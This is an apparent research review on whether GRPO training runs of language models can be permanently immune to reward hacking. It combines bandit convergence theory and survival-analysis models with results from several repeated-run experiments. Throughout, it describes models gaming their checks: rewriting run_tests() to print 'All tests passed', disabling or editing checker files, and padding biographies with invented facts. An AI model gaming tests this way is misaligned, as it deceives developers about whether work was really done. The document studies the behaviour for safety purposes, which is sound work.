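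A monitor that penalises the hacks it detects can make honest attempts earn more reward than hacks on average. Wong and colleagues calculated that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of problems. But on a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so the hack still earns more. In the December 2025 experiment, one run with a monitor of this accuracy still ended with widespread hacking.

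A model can even learn an exploit that earns less reward than the intended behaviour. Wong and colleagues also trained the model to answer medical questions in which half of the patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earned 1.0 and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5, yet the model learned to agree. For a model that doesn't know the right diagnosis, 0.5 is better than nothing. In practice, the rewards that matter are those for behaviour the model can already produce.

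The bandit algorithm also keeps a separate score for each action, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every answer to every problem. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that the guarantee does not hold for models with shared weights without further assumptions. In the worst case, such models can have exponentially many inferior solutions where training could stop improving. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves almost-sure convergence for a simple model with shared weights, but only under conditions on how the model represents the actions. Nobody has shown that a large language model meets such conditions.

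GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another departure. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that this division breaks convergence guarantees unless the standard deviation is 1 for every prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that it speeds up convergence under mild conditions. However, *Small steps no more* points to some faster methods in the bandit setting that, with positive probability, choose one inferior action forever. Those methods are not GRPO, but their failure shows that the guarantee depends on the details of the update.

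Other common settings also break the theorem's assumptions, but the effects matter less or could change in a longer run. The theorem assumes a constant learning rate, while the rate falls during these experiments. Deng and colleagues also use a KL penalty, which the bandit algorithm lacks. Their usual coefficient is only 0.001, so the penalty seems unlikely to outweigh a large difference in reward.

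Their sampling method is a more direct problem for the proper model. It uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, so it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) only from the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose writing a new run_tests() requires a token with a 1% probability, and likelier tokens already account for 97%. The model cannot produce the exploit at that point, even though the softmax gives that token a positive probability. If the same is true everywhere the exploit could begin, p is exactly zero, and more rollouts won't find it unless training first makes such a token more likely.

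## How could training close off an exploit for good?

Training can also push an exploit outside the range that top-p sampling draws from, even if the model could produce it at first. Suppose the top-p threshold is 95%, and a new run_tests() can begin with a token that has a 6% probability, while the most likely token has 90%. If training raises the most likely token to 96%, sampling will draw only that token, and the exploit can no longer begin there.

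Without such a cut-off, the softmax keeps every probability above zero. Some runs can still never find the exploit, but only if its probability falls fast enough.

### How fast the probability must fall

Let p_t be the probability that one rollout at step t uses the exploit successfully. With N rollouts per step and small probabilities, the chance that a run never samples the exploit is close to

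exp(−N(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …))

If the sum in brackets is infinite, every run samples the exploit sooner or later. If it is finite, some runs never do.

Suppose N = 256 and p starts at 10⁻⁵. If p falls as exp(−t/200), it halves about every 139 steps, and the expected number of exploits over all time is 256 × 10⁻⁵ × 200, or 0.51. About 60% of runs therefore never sample the exploit. The table compares this case with a constant p and with a decline that starts at the same rate but then slows.

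| Probability per rollout | Not sampled by step 400 | Not sampled by step 4,000 | Never sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁵ × exp(−t/200) | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 10⁻⁵ / (1 + t/200) | 57% | 21% | 0% |

The last row is the boundary case. Late in the run, p is close to c/t with c = 0.002, and the sum of 1/t grows without limit, so every run eventually samples the exploit. Half of the runs have sampled it by step 574, but 1% still have not after 1.6 million steps, and the average wait is infinite. At step 400, this case differs from the exponential one by only seven percentage points.

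The exploit was much more common in the run_tests() task. At the starting rate of 0.09%, with the same exponential decline, a run would sample about 46 hacks or attempts in total, so practically every run would sample at least one. If each had a 1% chance of starting a takeover, the expected number of takeovers per run would be 0.46, and hacking would never take over in about 63% of runs. A falling probability can therefore keep hacking from ever taking over in some runs, even when every run has sampled the exploit many times.

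### Reinforcing what the model already does

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when an update makes honest solutions more likely, it makes other answers less likely. Answers that the model didn't sample can become less likely even if they would have earned just as much reward.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often a group of rollouts leaves out a rare kind of success. Let μ be the probability that an answer to a problem earns the reward, and τ the probability that it does so in the rare way. The chance that a group of G rollouts produces a learning signal but contains no rare success is

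(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

The formula is about rare correct solutions, but it also applies to answers that pass by using the exploit, because they earn the same reward. If 20% of answers pass and 0.09% pass by using the exploit, 96% of groups of sixteen answers train the model but don't contain the exploit, and 1.4% contain it.

The losses are worst at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often produce no signal and very large ones usually include the rare successes. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a learner with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. At intermediate group sizes, the total probability of a correct action rose quickly, but most of the individual correct actions became less likely than at the start. With 131,072 samples per update, almost none of them became less likely. Language models showed a similar trade-off on a set of competition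 mathematics problems. Raising the group size from 2 to 8 improved the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but reduced the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

A common behaviour also gains faster than a rare one that earns the same reward. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived

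d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If honest solutions have a probability of 20% and fake passes 0.09%, both have the same a, yet the log-ratio moves in favour of honest solutions at a rate of 0.199a. In a grid with several equally good targets, GRPO ended up putting most of its probability on just one of them, even with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The equation also shows when this feedback stops. Once every answer earns the same reward, a is zero and the ratio no longer changes.

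Researchers usually track the loss of variety through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Studies of GRPO-style training consistently report that entropy falls rapidly, which is called entropy collapse, according to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which means that most of the lost variety comes from reinforcing successes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, GRPO and two related algorithms push a model to concentrate its probability on fewer strategies. Entropy collapse also makes top-p sampling more restrictive, because one token alone has over 95% of the probability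 at more points.

Entropy can fall because a model has lost useful options, but also because training has removed errors or redundant wording, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) provides better evidence of lost options, from a model that selects tools for genomics questions. During one GRPO run, entropy fell to less than a third of its starting value, and the share of groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal, rose from 66.9% to 80.0%. About half of the signal lost this way was on questions that the model was answering wrongly. For 6.7% of all questions, sampling had stopped producing a signal although the model was wrong and a better choice of tools was available. GRPO can evidently fail to reach a better-rewarded behaviour, at least for the length of a run.

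Researchers disagree on whether longer training brings rare behaviour back. Plyusov and colleagues cite some studies in which trained models solve fewer problems than their starting models when both get many attempts, and others in which prolonged or carefully scaled training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. They regard the question as open. The dispute is about correct solutions, but the same processes would act on an exploit.

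### Learning rules that commit too fast

The convergence proofs in the previous section apply to plain policy gradient with a softmax, which never stops trying the best action. Some faster learning rules do stop. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explained the difference with a quantity they call the committal rate. If a learner draws the same action at every step and the combined probability of all other actions falls like 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps, its committal rate for that action is α. They proved that a learner can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

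Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, the boundary case p = c/t. Natural policy gradient, a faster method, has an infinite rate. When it draws action a and receives reward r, natural policy gradient adds ηr/π(a) to that action's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. Each draw raises the score by at least ηr, so the probability of drawing any other action shrinks exponentially as the same action is repeated.

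For example, let two actions start out equally likely, with ηr = 0.5 for the worse one. The chance of drawing the worse action at every step is

0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.94 × … = 0.24

So 24% of runs never try the better action, however long they last. Mei and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of learners, any rule that can converge faster than 1/t must sometimes fail this way. They suggest this is one reason practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, GRPO's predecessor, give such different results with different random seeds.

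The size of the immune fraction is easier to calculate in a model from *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* by Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004). A learner chooses option A with probability x and option B otherwise. If the chosen option succeeds, its probability moves a fraction γ of the way towards 1. If it fails, nothing changes. When A is the better option and B succeeds with probability p_B, the chance that the learner settles on B forever is at least

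(1 − x)^(1/(p_B γ))

Suppose an exploit always succeeds but is tried with a starting probability of only x = 0.001, while honest work succeeds 35% of the time. With a learning rate of γ = 0.01, at least 75% of runs settle on honest work. With γ = 0.001, the guarantee falls to at least 6%. Lamberton and colleagues also proved an upper limit on this share, which is at most about 3% when γ = 0.00001. In this model, some runs do settle on honest work for good, but their share depends heavily on the learning rate.

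If both options succeed equally often, the exploit's chance of taking over is its starting probability x, and in all other runs it dies out. The outcome depends on luck, much as in a Pólya urn, where one draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so early luck reinforces itself. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO's treatment of equally correct answers to such an urn. In the standard urn, however, each new ball matters less as the total grows, and Lamberton and colleagues show that neither colour's share goes to zero. The exploit dies out only when the updates stay large enough. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the random part of GRPO's updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the number of rollouts in a group, so larger groups reduce the role of luck.

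These theorems do not carry over directly to GRPO. Natural policy gradient and the two-armed rule make an action more likely whenever it succeeds, even if the learner has sampled no other action for a thousand steps. GRPO does not update the model on a problem that the model always solves, so the exploit's probability would stay small but constant unless training on other problems lowered it.

GRPO can produce an exponential decline when the exploit earns less than honest work. *VSPO* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which, at every step, the ratio between a worse option's probability and that of the best option shrinks by the factor

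exp(−η(1 − 1/G)Δ/σ)

where Δ is the gap in reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. An exploit that a monitor usually catches could disappear this way. For one that earns exactly as much as a correct solution, Δ is zero and the factor is 1, so this mechanism does not make it any rarer.

### When honest work earns nearly all the reward

Even an exploit that the model still samples may never take over if it brings no extra reward. When a share s of a group's rollouts earns the full reward and the rest earn a single lower amount, each success gets an advantage of

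√((1 − s)/s)

In a group of sixteen samples, each success gets a normalized advantage of 3.9 if it is the only one, 1.0 if eight succeed, and 0.26 if fifteen do. A fake pass among fifteen correct solutions has no effect on training, because all sixteen samples get the same reward. This weaker reinforcement when correct solutions are common is the most plausible reason a run would not learn to hack after sampling the exploit many times, and it fits Wong and colleagues' finding of less hacking on easier problems.

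For the protection to be complete, the model must solve nearly every problem on which the exploit could appear. Suppose it never solves 5% of the 992 training problems. Those 50 problems would still appear once every 62 steps, producing 800 rollouts in which a single fake pass would earn an advantage of 3.9. Training could therefore keep providing opportunities to reinforce the exploit even with an average success rate of 95%. The hazard would be lower than at the start, but it would not fall to zero unless the exploit also disappeared from the unsolved problems.

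Equal rewards also mean that training does not eliminate the exploit. The exploit keeps whatever probability it had when the model mastered the task, and it would regain an advantage if honest solutions became less reliable.

### A learning rate that runs out

A run that hasn't learned an exploit can't learn it once the learning rate is zero, and a cosine schedule brings the rate close to zero well before training ends. If the schedule starts at the full rate and reaches zero at step 400, the last 100 steps add up to about five steps at the full rate, and the last 40 add up to about a third of one step. A run that first sampled the exploit at step 360 would have almost no learning left in which the exploit could take over. A low rate of new hacking near the end of such a run may only reflect the schedule, and a longer schedule would remove the protection.

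Lowering the learning rate does not always freeze a run. In the two-armed model, the learner can get stuck at a random point between the two options if the learning rates over all steps have a finite sum. If the rate falls as C/(n + C) at step n, the sum is infinite, and Lamberton and colleagues proved that the learner always reaches the better option if C is at most 1/p_B. If honest work succeeds 35% of the time (p_B = 0.35), C can be up to about 2.9. A constant rate sometimes fails to reach the better option, so lowering the rate in the right way can make a run more certain to find the exploit, although it may take much longer.

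A frozen model also keeps whatever probability of hacking it had when it stopped changing. If it fakes a pass in one answer out of a thousand, it will keep doing so at that rate, even though the run never counts as one that hacks.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The reference model in the KL penalty is usually the one that training started from. Let β be the strength of the penalty, R_e and R_h the rewards for the exploit and for an honest solution, and P₀ the probabilities in the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the best possible trained model satisfies

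log(P(exploit)/P(honest)) = log(P₀(exploit)/P₀(honest)) + (R_e − R_h)/β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as before training. A model that began with 20% honest solutions and 0.09% fake passes, and then stopped failing, would end with about 0.45% fake passes. The penalty would keep the exploit at that level, but each step of 256 rollouts would still contain about one fake pass for as long as the run lasted.

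With a weak penalty, even a slight difference in reward determines whether an exploit is rare or dominant. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, an exploit would make up about one answer in five million if it earned 0.01 less than an honest solution, and 99% of answers if it earned 0.01 more.

The exploit's probability stays above zero in all of these cases. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the best model under the penalty. A constant floor, however low, makes the sum of p_t infinite, so every run would eventually sample the exploit. With a floor of 10⁻⁹ and 256 rollouts per step, the average wait would be 3.9 million steps. The penalty can therefore make an exploit rare enough to ignore in practice, but it rules out the strict immunity that a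 probability shrinking toward zero could give. Top-p sampling could still reduce the probability to exactly zero.

In practice, training may go below the floor. *ARMOR* (2026) used two measures of how far models moved from the reference. Strengthening the usual penalty sharply reduced the divergence it targets, but the second measure, which rises when a model drops behaviours the reference had, fell much more slowly. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single outcome and needs careful tuning to stop models from settling on one.

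A stronger penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy in training, according to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025). In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 over a long run delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy was substantially lower. Developers who want capable models therefore have a reason to keep the penalty weak, which makes it easier for an exploit to fade or to take over.

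### When hacking recedes and then returns

All these arguments for immunity depend on the assumption that an exploit keeps declining once it starts to decline. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) found runs in which the exploit did not keep declining. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems with the same run_tests() flaw and the same rewards.

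In the first ten steps or so, a large fraction of rollouts rewrote the test function. Most of these attempts failed because the replacement contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models shifted from rewriting tests to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting tests, but the new replacements just printed a message such as "All tests passed". This worked, and it soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models. On held-out problems, the trained Phi model hacked 99.9% of the time and the Llama model 78.9%.

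The early hacking attempts in these runs declined because they earned little, but later attempts used a different version of the exploit that earned full reward. Someone who stopped the runs at step 20 would have seen only the decline and might have expected the rate of attempts to reach zero. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work indirectly taught the models what a passable output looks like. The working version may also have had a low probability from the start and taken over once a few rollouts had used it. In either case, reducing one version of the exploit did not remove similar ones.

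The retreat lasted only about fifteen steps, so it is weak evidence that runs that stay clean for hundreds of steps are not immune. The experiments on what ended the retreat are more informative. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, the Phi model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking during training, but the Llama model, which solved fewer problems, did.

They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest period and led to earlier successful hacking in both models, including the Phi model, which had stayed honest without a cap. The exploit was the same throughout, so the change in timing came from the amount of honest reinforcement. This supports the idea that honest success can keep a model from hacking, but the Phi model could still learn the exploit and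 stayed honest only while it kept receiving enough of that reinforcement.

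## What have experiments with repeated runs found?

The most direct way to find out whether a clean run would hack later is to keep training it, as Wong and colleagues did. Six of their ten runs on easier problems had hacked by step 400, and almost nothing changed when they trained all ten to step 800.

### Hard problems and easier ones

The ten runs on easier problems were compared with ten runs that differed only in using harder problems. All twenty used the model Qwen3-4B, with no monitor to penalise hacking. The easy set consisted of the 992 easiest problems available.

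All ten runs on the hard set hacked within 400 steps. If difficulty made no difference, the chance that all four clean runs would be in the easy group is 4.3%, or 8.7% in a two-sided test, so there is only moderate evidence that the share of runs that hack differs between the sets. The result also doesn't rule out immune runs on hard problems. The 95% confidence interval for the share still clean at step 400 is 0 to 0.31, which overlaps the interval for the easy set.

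The evidence on timing is stronger. The average delay on the easy set was about 70 steps (p < 0.001), and the true delay may be longer because the average excludes runs that never hacked.

The exploit could still have raised the reward in the four clean runs, because the model failed about half of its attempts on the easy set at the start of training.

Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Hacking set in slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first hack appeared no later than before, but hacking took longer to take over, and the first 50 hacks in a run earned smaller advantages on average. This supports the view that the timing in this task depends more on the takeover stage than on discovery.

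### From 400 steps to 800

Wong and colleagues tested each model at steps 400 and 800 to check whether the runs on easy problems had just needed more time. They used 238 problems that the model had not trained on, drawn from the same pool as the hard set. They also renamed the test function, so that a model that had only memorised the name run_tests() would not appear to hack. Each run's hacking rate barely changed between the two steps, and the average across the ten runs stayed the same.

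They do not report how many runs met the criterion for onset between steps 400 and 800, but the averages make a new onset unlikely. In the December 2025 version of the experiment, models trained without a monitor hacked on about 79% of test answers. If one of the four clean runs had reached that level by step 800, the average across all ten would have risen by about eight percentage points. The four clean runs probably stayed clean, and the other six probably continued to hack.

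Wong and colleagues conclude that training had converged, and that easier problems had changed what the models learned rather than just slowing training. Their result is the best evidence so far that some runs settle into solving problems without reward hacking.

It is less clear how much the models could still learn during the extra 400 steps. The cosine schedule of the original runs peaked at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ after ten steps. Wong and colleagues do not say how they set it after step 400, and the options differ greatly:

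- If they kept the rate near zero, where a 400-step curve ends, the models could hardly have changed.
- If they switched to an 800-step curve at its halfway point, the extension added the equivalent of about 73 steps at the full rate.
- If they restarted the 400-step curve from the top, the extension added the equivalent of about 200 full-rate steps, as much as the original run.

The amount of later hacking that the extension rules out therefore depends on a setting that is not public. Wong and colleagues extended only the runs on the easy set because of their budget. A single 400-step run takes 8 to 12 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

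### A task where every run hacked

In another task from the same study, the model wrote short biographies of famous people. The reward combined scores for correctness, detail and writing quality, and the flaw was that detail counted double. The model learned to fill its biographies with invented dates, names and awards.

After 200 steps without a monitor, ten runs in which detail counted double had an average detail score of 0.96, compared with 0.37 for runs in which it did not. The share of correct claims fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 in the other runs. The standard error of the detail score was 0.01, so all ten runs must have ended close to the average. Wong and colleagues stopped these runs at step 200 partly because hacking began so early.

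This exploit doesn't depend on the model finding a rare behavior, because almost any biography can include one more invented detail, and each addition can raise the reward a little. Repeated runs may differ more when the exploit starts out rare, as in the run_tests() task.

In the study's medical task, the model already agreed with some patients' wrong diagnoses before training, and it did so more often as training went on. The runs therefore don't divide into clean and hacked ones, so Wong and colleagues measured how often each model hacked instead of counting hacked runs.

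### A recipe with no recorded hacking

Deng and colleagues collected a much larger set of 325 runs to develop their simulator. The runs cover 33 recipes, which vary in model size, problem order, learning rate, number of rollouts and strength of the KL penalty. 305 runs use the run_tests() exploit, and the other 20 use the task in which a model can hardcode the example outputs.

Most of these runs are shorter than those of Wong and colleagues. On the run_tests() task, the 195 runs of the 0.6-billion-weight model lasted 239 steps on average, and the 110 runs of the 4-billion-weight model lasted 193. Runs on the other task lasted up to 400 steps.

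We could learn a lot about clean runs from this collection, but the published results don't include a count of them. Deng and colleagues record the onset of hacking in a clean run as the last training step, so it looks the same as a run that first hacked at that step. A run can also count as clean even if nearly half of its rollouts hack.

Deng and colleagues took the ten runs of the recipe with a low learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵) and split them at random into two groups of five, 100 times. The median onsets of the two groups matched exactly every time, so the prediction error was zero. For the other seven recipes, the average error was between 9% and 45%.

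The likely reason is that the runs reached the horizon and so received the same recorded value. The median could stay the same even if one or two runs hacked earlier, but the error for the 20th percentile was also exactly zero. The 20th percentile of five runs, as usually calculated, depends on the two earliest onsets, so even one earlier run would have caused an error. Probably none of the ten runs hacked before the horizon, although this is inferred from the errors because Deng and colleagues don't report a count.

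The lower learning rate is a simpler explanation than immunity for why all ten runs were clean. At three sevenths of the standard rate, a run of 193 steps allows about as much learning as 83 steps at the standard rate. That is close to the 80 to 100 steps that hacking took to begin in the December 2025 experiment, so these runs may have stopped just before it would have started. The simulator, in which no run is permanently immune, also predicted that hacking would not reach the threshold before the runs ended.

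### When a run collapses

A run can also avoid hacking because its model stops producing useful answers, which researchers call collapse. If a study counts only hacks, a collapsed run can look like an immune one.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on basic Python problems in ten runs of 120 steps each. The prompt showed one test, and the model earned a reward of 1 for passing it, minus a small amount for the length of its code. The other tests stayed hidden, so the model could earn the reward by writing code that worked only for the visible test, and no monitor penalised this.

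Jiang and colleagues then gave each trained model 60 new problems and sorted the runs into three groups. They classified a run as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, and as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points higher than its pass rate on all the tests. They called any other run "alive and honest".

| Result at step 120 | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed all the tests |
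|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90–100% | 1.7% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| "Alive and honest" | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

The "alive and honest" run passed the visible test on five of the 60 problems and solved none of them fully. With three fewer passes, it would have counted as collapsed. Jiang and colleagues note that the labels are not a judgement about whether the code was honest. None of the ten runs ended with a model that could solve these problems.

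The number of clean runs therefore depends on how a study treats collapse. Three of the ten runs would count as honest if judged only by the gap between the two pass rates. Jiang and colleagues added the third category after a model that solved nothing had counted as honest under that rule. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if its rate of correct answers falls below half of the untrained model's rate. All ten runs would probably count as hacking under their rule, because even the "alive and honest" model solved nothing.

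Once a model has collapsed, GRPO may not be able to repair it, because a group of rollouts that all fail and earn the same reward provides no training signal. The length penalty may make the collapse worse. When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into large advantages. Training could then push the model toward shorter and shorter answers, whether or not they work.

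Collapse does not explain the four clean runs on easy programming problems. Wong and colleagues found it in only 12 of their 670 training runs, and all 12 used either a monitor or partial credit. In one of the 12, which used a version of the task with no exploit, the answers suddenly grew longer until every one hit the length limit.

Statisticians call an event that prevents the event of interest a competing risk. Suppose that a run has a constant hazard h of hacking and a constant hazard c of collapsing, and that collapse is permanent. The share of runs that eventually hack is then

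h / (h + c)

If the hazard of hacking and the hazard of the model breaking are in the ratio 7 to 2, 78% of runs eventually hack. The other 22% never do because their models break first, so a developer would count them as failed runs. The survival curve for hacking levels off at 0.22, as in a cure model, even though every run can still hack while its model works.

Collapse can also become more common as training continues. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues penalised suspected hacks and extended ten runs from step 120 to step 360. One of the monitors they tested also penalised much honest code. By step 360, seven of the ten models trained with it passed none of the 60 test problems, and nine returned an empty file in at least 88% of attempts. None of the ten hacked successfully on any problem, so the hacking rate alone would have made the training look like a complete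 success.

Some collapsed models recover. In a run with another monitor, one model returned only empty files at step 120. By step 240, it did so in 17% of attempts and passed 17% of the problems honestly. The monitor may have scored answers differently even when they all failed, which would have given GRPO a difference to learn from.

### The same model can hack under one recipe and not another

All three runs without a monitor in the December 2025 experiment hacked within 200 steps. Single runs with reworded prompts or slightly different exploits also hacked in that time. However, one person who later ran the published code without a monitor saw almost no hacking. The cause is unknown and could be an error in the setup, so this is weak evidence of a run without hacking.

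Whether GPT-OSS 120b, an open model from OpenAI, learns to hack can depend heavily on how it is trained. In one experiment, researchers trained it, a smaller GPT-OSS model and two models from the Olmo 3 family on programming problems that had three built-in exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tested. One of the Olmo runs learned to hack but later stopped.

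The researchers then removed the descriptions from the prompt and instead, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the models on invented articles about the exploits. They trained each model twice. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack in a different experiment without being given a description of the exploits, so those clean runs don't show that GPT-OSS models hack only when the prompt tells them how. That experiment used a wider range of programming tasks, which the researchers had arranged to encourage exploration. They also trained Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which learned to hack on some tasks but never found an exploit on one group of them.

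Partway through training, the same researchers added a prompt that strongly forbade hacking. The hacking rate dropped at first but soon rose again. The decline in Wu and Tang's runs was also temporary.

### A few demonstrations can change the outcome

*Countdown-Code* provides a more controlled comparison. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can also earn the reward by changing the numbers, the target or the check.

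Of the eight models trained with reinforcement learning on this task, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. Training lasted roughly 500 to 600 steps, with five passes through 4,000 problems at a batch size of 32.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six clean models on 15,599 example answers before starting reinforcement learning again. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the examples, and the researchers kept only those that passed the check. Of these, 187 (about 1.2%) passed by cheating.

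After this, most of the six models learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. Qwen3-4B and Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B remained near zero.

The models had started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate of almost zero both times, so a low starting rate did not mean that a model would never hack. Fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to change the outcome, most likely because it made the exploit easier to find. Without it, the models might have found the exploit after far more rollouts, or never. The experiment does not show which, because fine-tuning changed the training procedure and nobody extended the original runs.

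Llama3.1-8B is a better candidate for lasting resistance because it saw the exploit many times without learning to use it. But the exploit may still have been too rare in the data for the model to learn it. When 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples were cheats, Llama3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time. Those 100 different cheating examples were fewer than the 187 in the first experiment, but they made up a larger share of the data. When the share was 10% or 20%, the model reached a similar rate sooner.

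The demonstrations also affected which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found its own exploit, changing the target to match a sum it could do, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the demonstrations, almost always disabled the check. A run that seems immune to one exploit may therefore have learned a different one first.

Some of the models that learned to hack in *Countdown-Code* had been solving puzzles correctly and stopped doing so. Honest success therefore did not always prevent hacking, although more of it delayed hacking in Wu and Tang's experiment. The results may differ because the *Countdown-Code* models still failed enough puzzles for hacking to earn more reward.

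### The results side by side

The table includes only runs without a penalty for hacking, and a run counts as having hacked if it met its own study's criterion. The rows for *Countdown-Code* compare different models, so they do not show how much repeated runs of one recipe vary.

| Recipe | Runs | Horizon (steps) | Hacked | Not hacked | Extended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, hard programming problems | 10 | 400 | 10 | 0 | No |
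| Wong and colleagues, easy programming problems | 10 | 400 | 6 | 4 | To 800, with almost no change |
| Wong and colleagues, biographies | 10 | 200 | 10 (inferred) | 0 (inferred) | No |
| Deng and colleagues, low learning rate | 10 | About 200 (inferred) | 0 (inferred) | 10 (inferred) | No |
| Deng and colleagues, the other 32 recipes | 315 | Varies | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, one visible test | 10 | 120 | 7 | 1, plus 2 collapsed | No |
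| December 2025 version of the run_tests() task | 3 | 200 | 3 | 0 | No |
| *Countdown-Code*, reinforcement learning only | 8 models | About 500–600 | 2 | 6 | No |
| *Countdown-Code*, after examples with 1.2% cheating | 6 models | About 500–600 | Most | Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero | No |

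## Can runs of fixed length reveal an immune fraction?

Ten runs that stop at step 400 give an estimate of S(400), the fraction of runs that have not reward hacked by that step. The immune fraction is the value at which S(t) levels off, which may be much lower. Any number of additional 400-step runs would only make the estimate of S(400) more precise, because none of them show whether S(t) falls further after step 400.

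### An upper limit but no lower limit

Suppose every run stops at step T. A run either has an onset by step T or is still clean there, and the probabilities of these results depend only on S(t) up to T. Now choose any number q between 0 and S(T), and continue the curve after T as

S(t) = q + (S(T) − q) exp(−(t − T)/b)

with any positive b. This continuation starts at S(T), never rises and levels off at q. The curve before T is the same for every choice of q, so every possible set of results has the same probability whichever q is true. Without further assumptions, the immune fraction could therefore be anything from 0 to S(T). It can't be higher, because every immune run is clean at step T.

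*A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (Dobler and Musta, 2023) makes the same point about medical studies that end too early.

A small experiment also leaves S(T) uncertain. With four clean runs out of ten, the 95% upper limit on S(400) is 0.70, so the immune fraction could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70. With two clean runs out of five, the upper limit is 0.81. More runs would make the estimate of S(400) more precise, and longer runs would lower the upper limit on the immune fraction if some of the clean runs hacked, but neither can raise the lower limit above zero.

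Longer runs can still provide evidence against particular proper models. If the hazard were constant at 0.0023, four runs that were clean at step 400 would have only a 2.5% chance of all staying clean to step 800. In the gamma frailty model with k = 2 and L = 0.0066, where every run eventually hacks but some are very slow, the chance is 30%. Wong and colleagues' extension to step 800 is therefore good evidence against a constant hazard, provided the learning rate stayed high enough for hacking to develop, but weak evidence against a model in which some runs are very slow.

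### Assuming the shape of the tail

A parametric model appears to avoid the problem because it assumes a formula for S_u(t), the survival curve of susceptible runs. The onsets before step T determine the formula's parameters, and the formula then gives the share of susceptible runs that are still clean at T. Any clean runs beyond those the formula accounts for must be immune.

Suppose that six of ten runs hack at steps 90, 110, 130, 150, 170 and 200, and that the other four are clean at step 400. These onset steps are invented. Fitting two mixture models by maximum likelihood gives:

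| Assumed curve for susceptible runs | Estimated immune fraction | Gain in log-likelihood over q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Weibull | 0.40 | 5.0 |

The Weibull model can fit the cluster of onsets closely. In its best fit, almost every susceptible run hacks by step 250, so all four clean runs count as immune. A constant hazard spreads onsets out more, so some of the clean runs could be susceptible but not yet have hacked.

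In a third model, 60% of runs follow the same Weibull curve and the other 40% have a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000 per step, so no run is immune. Four slow runs have a 98% chance of all reaching step 400 without hacking, so this model fits almost exactly as well as the Weibull model with 40% immune runs.

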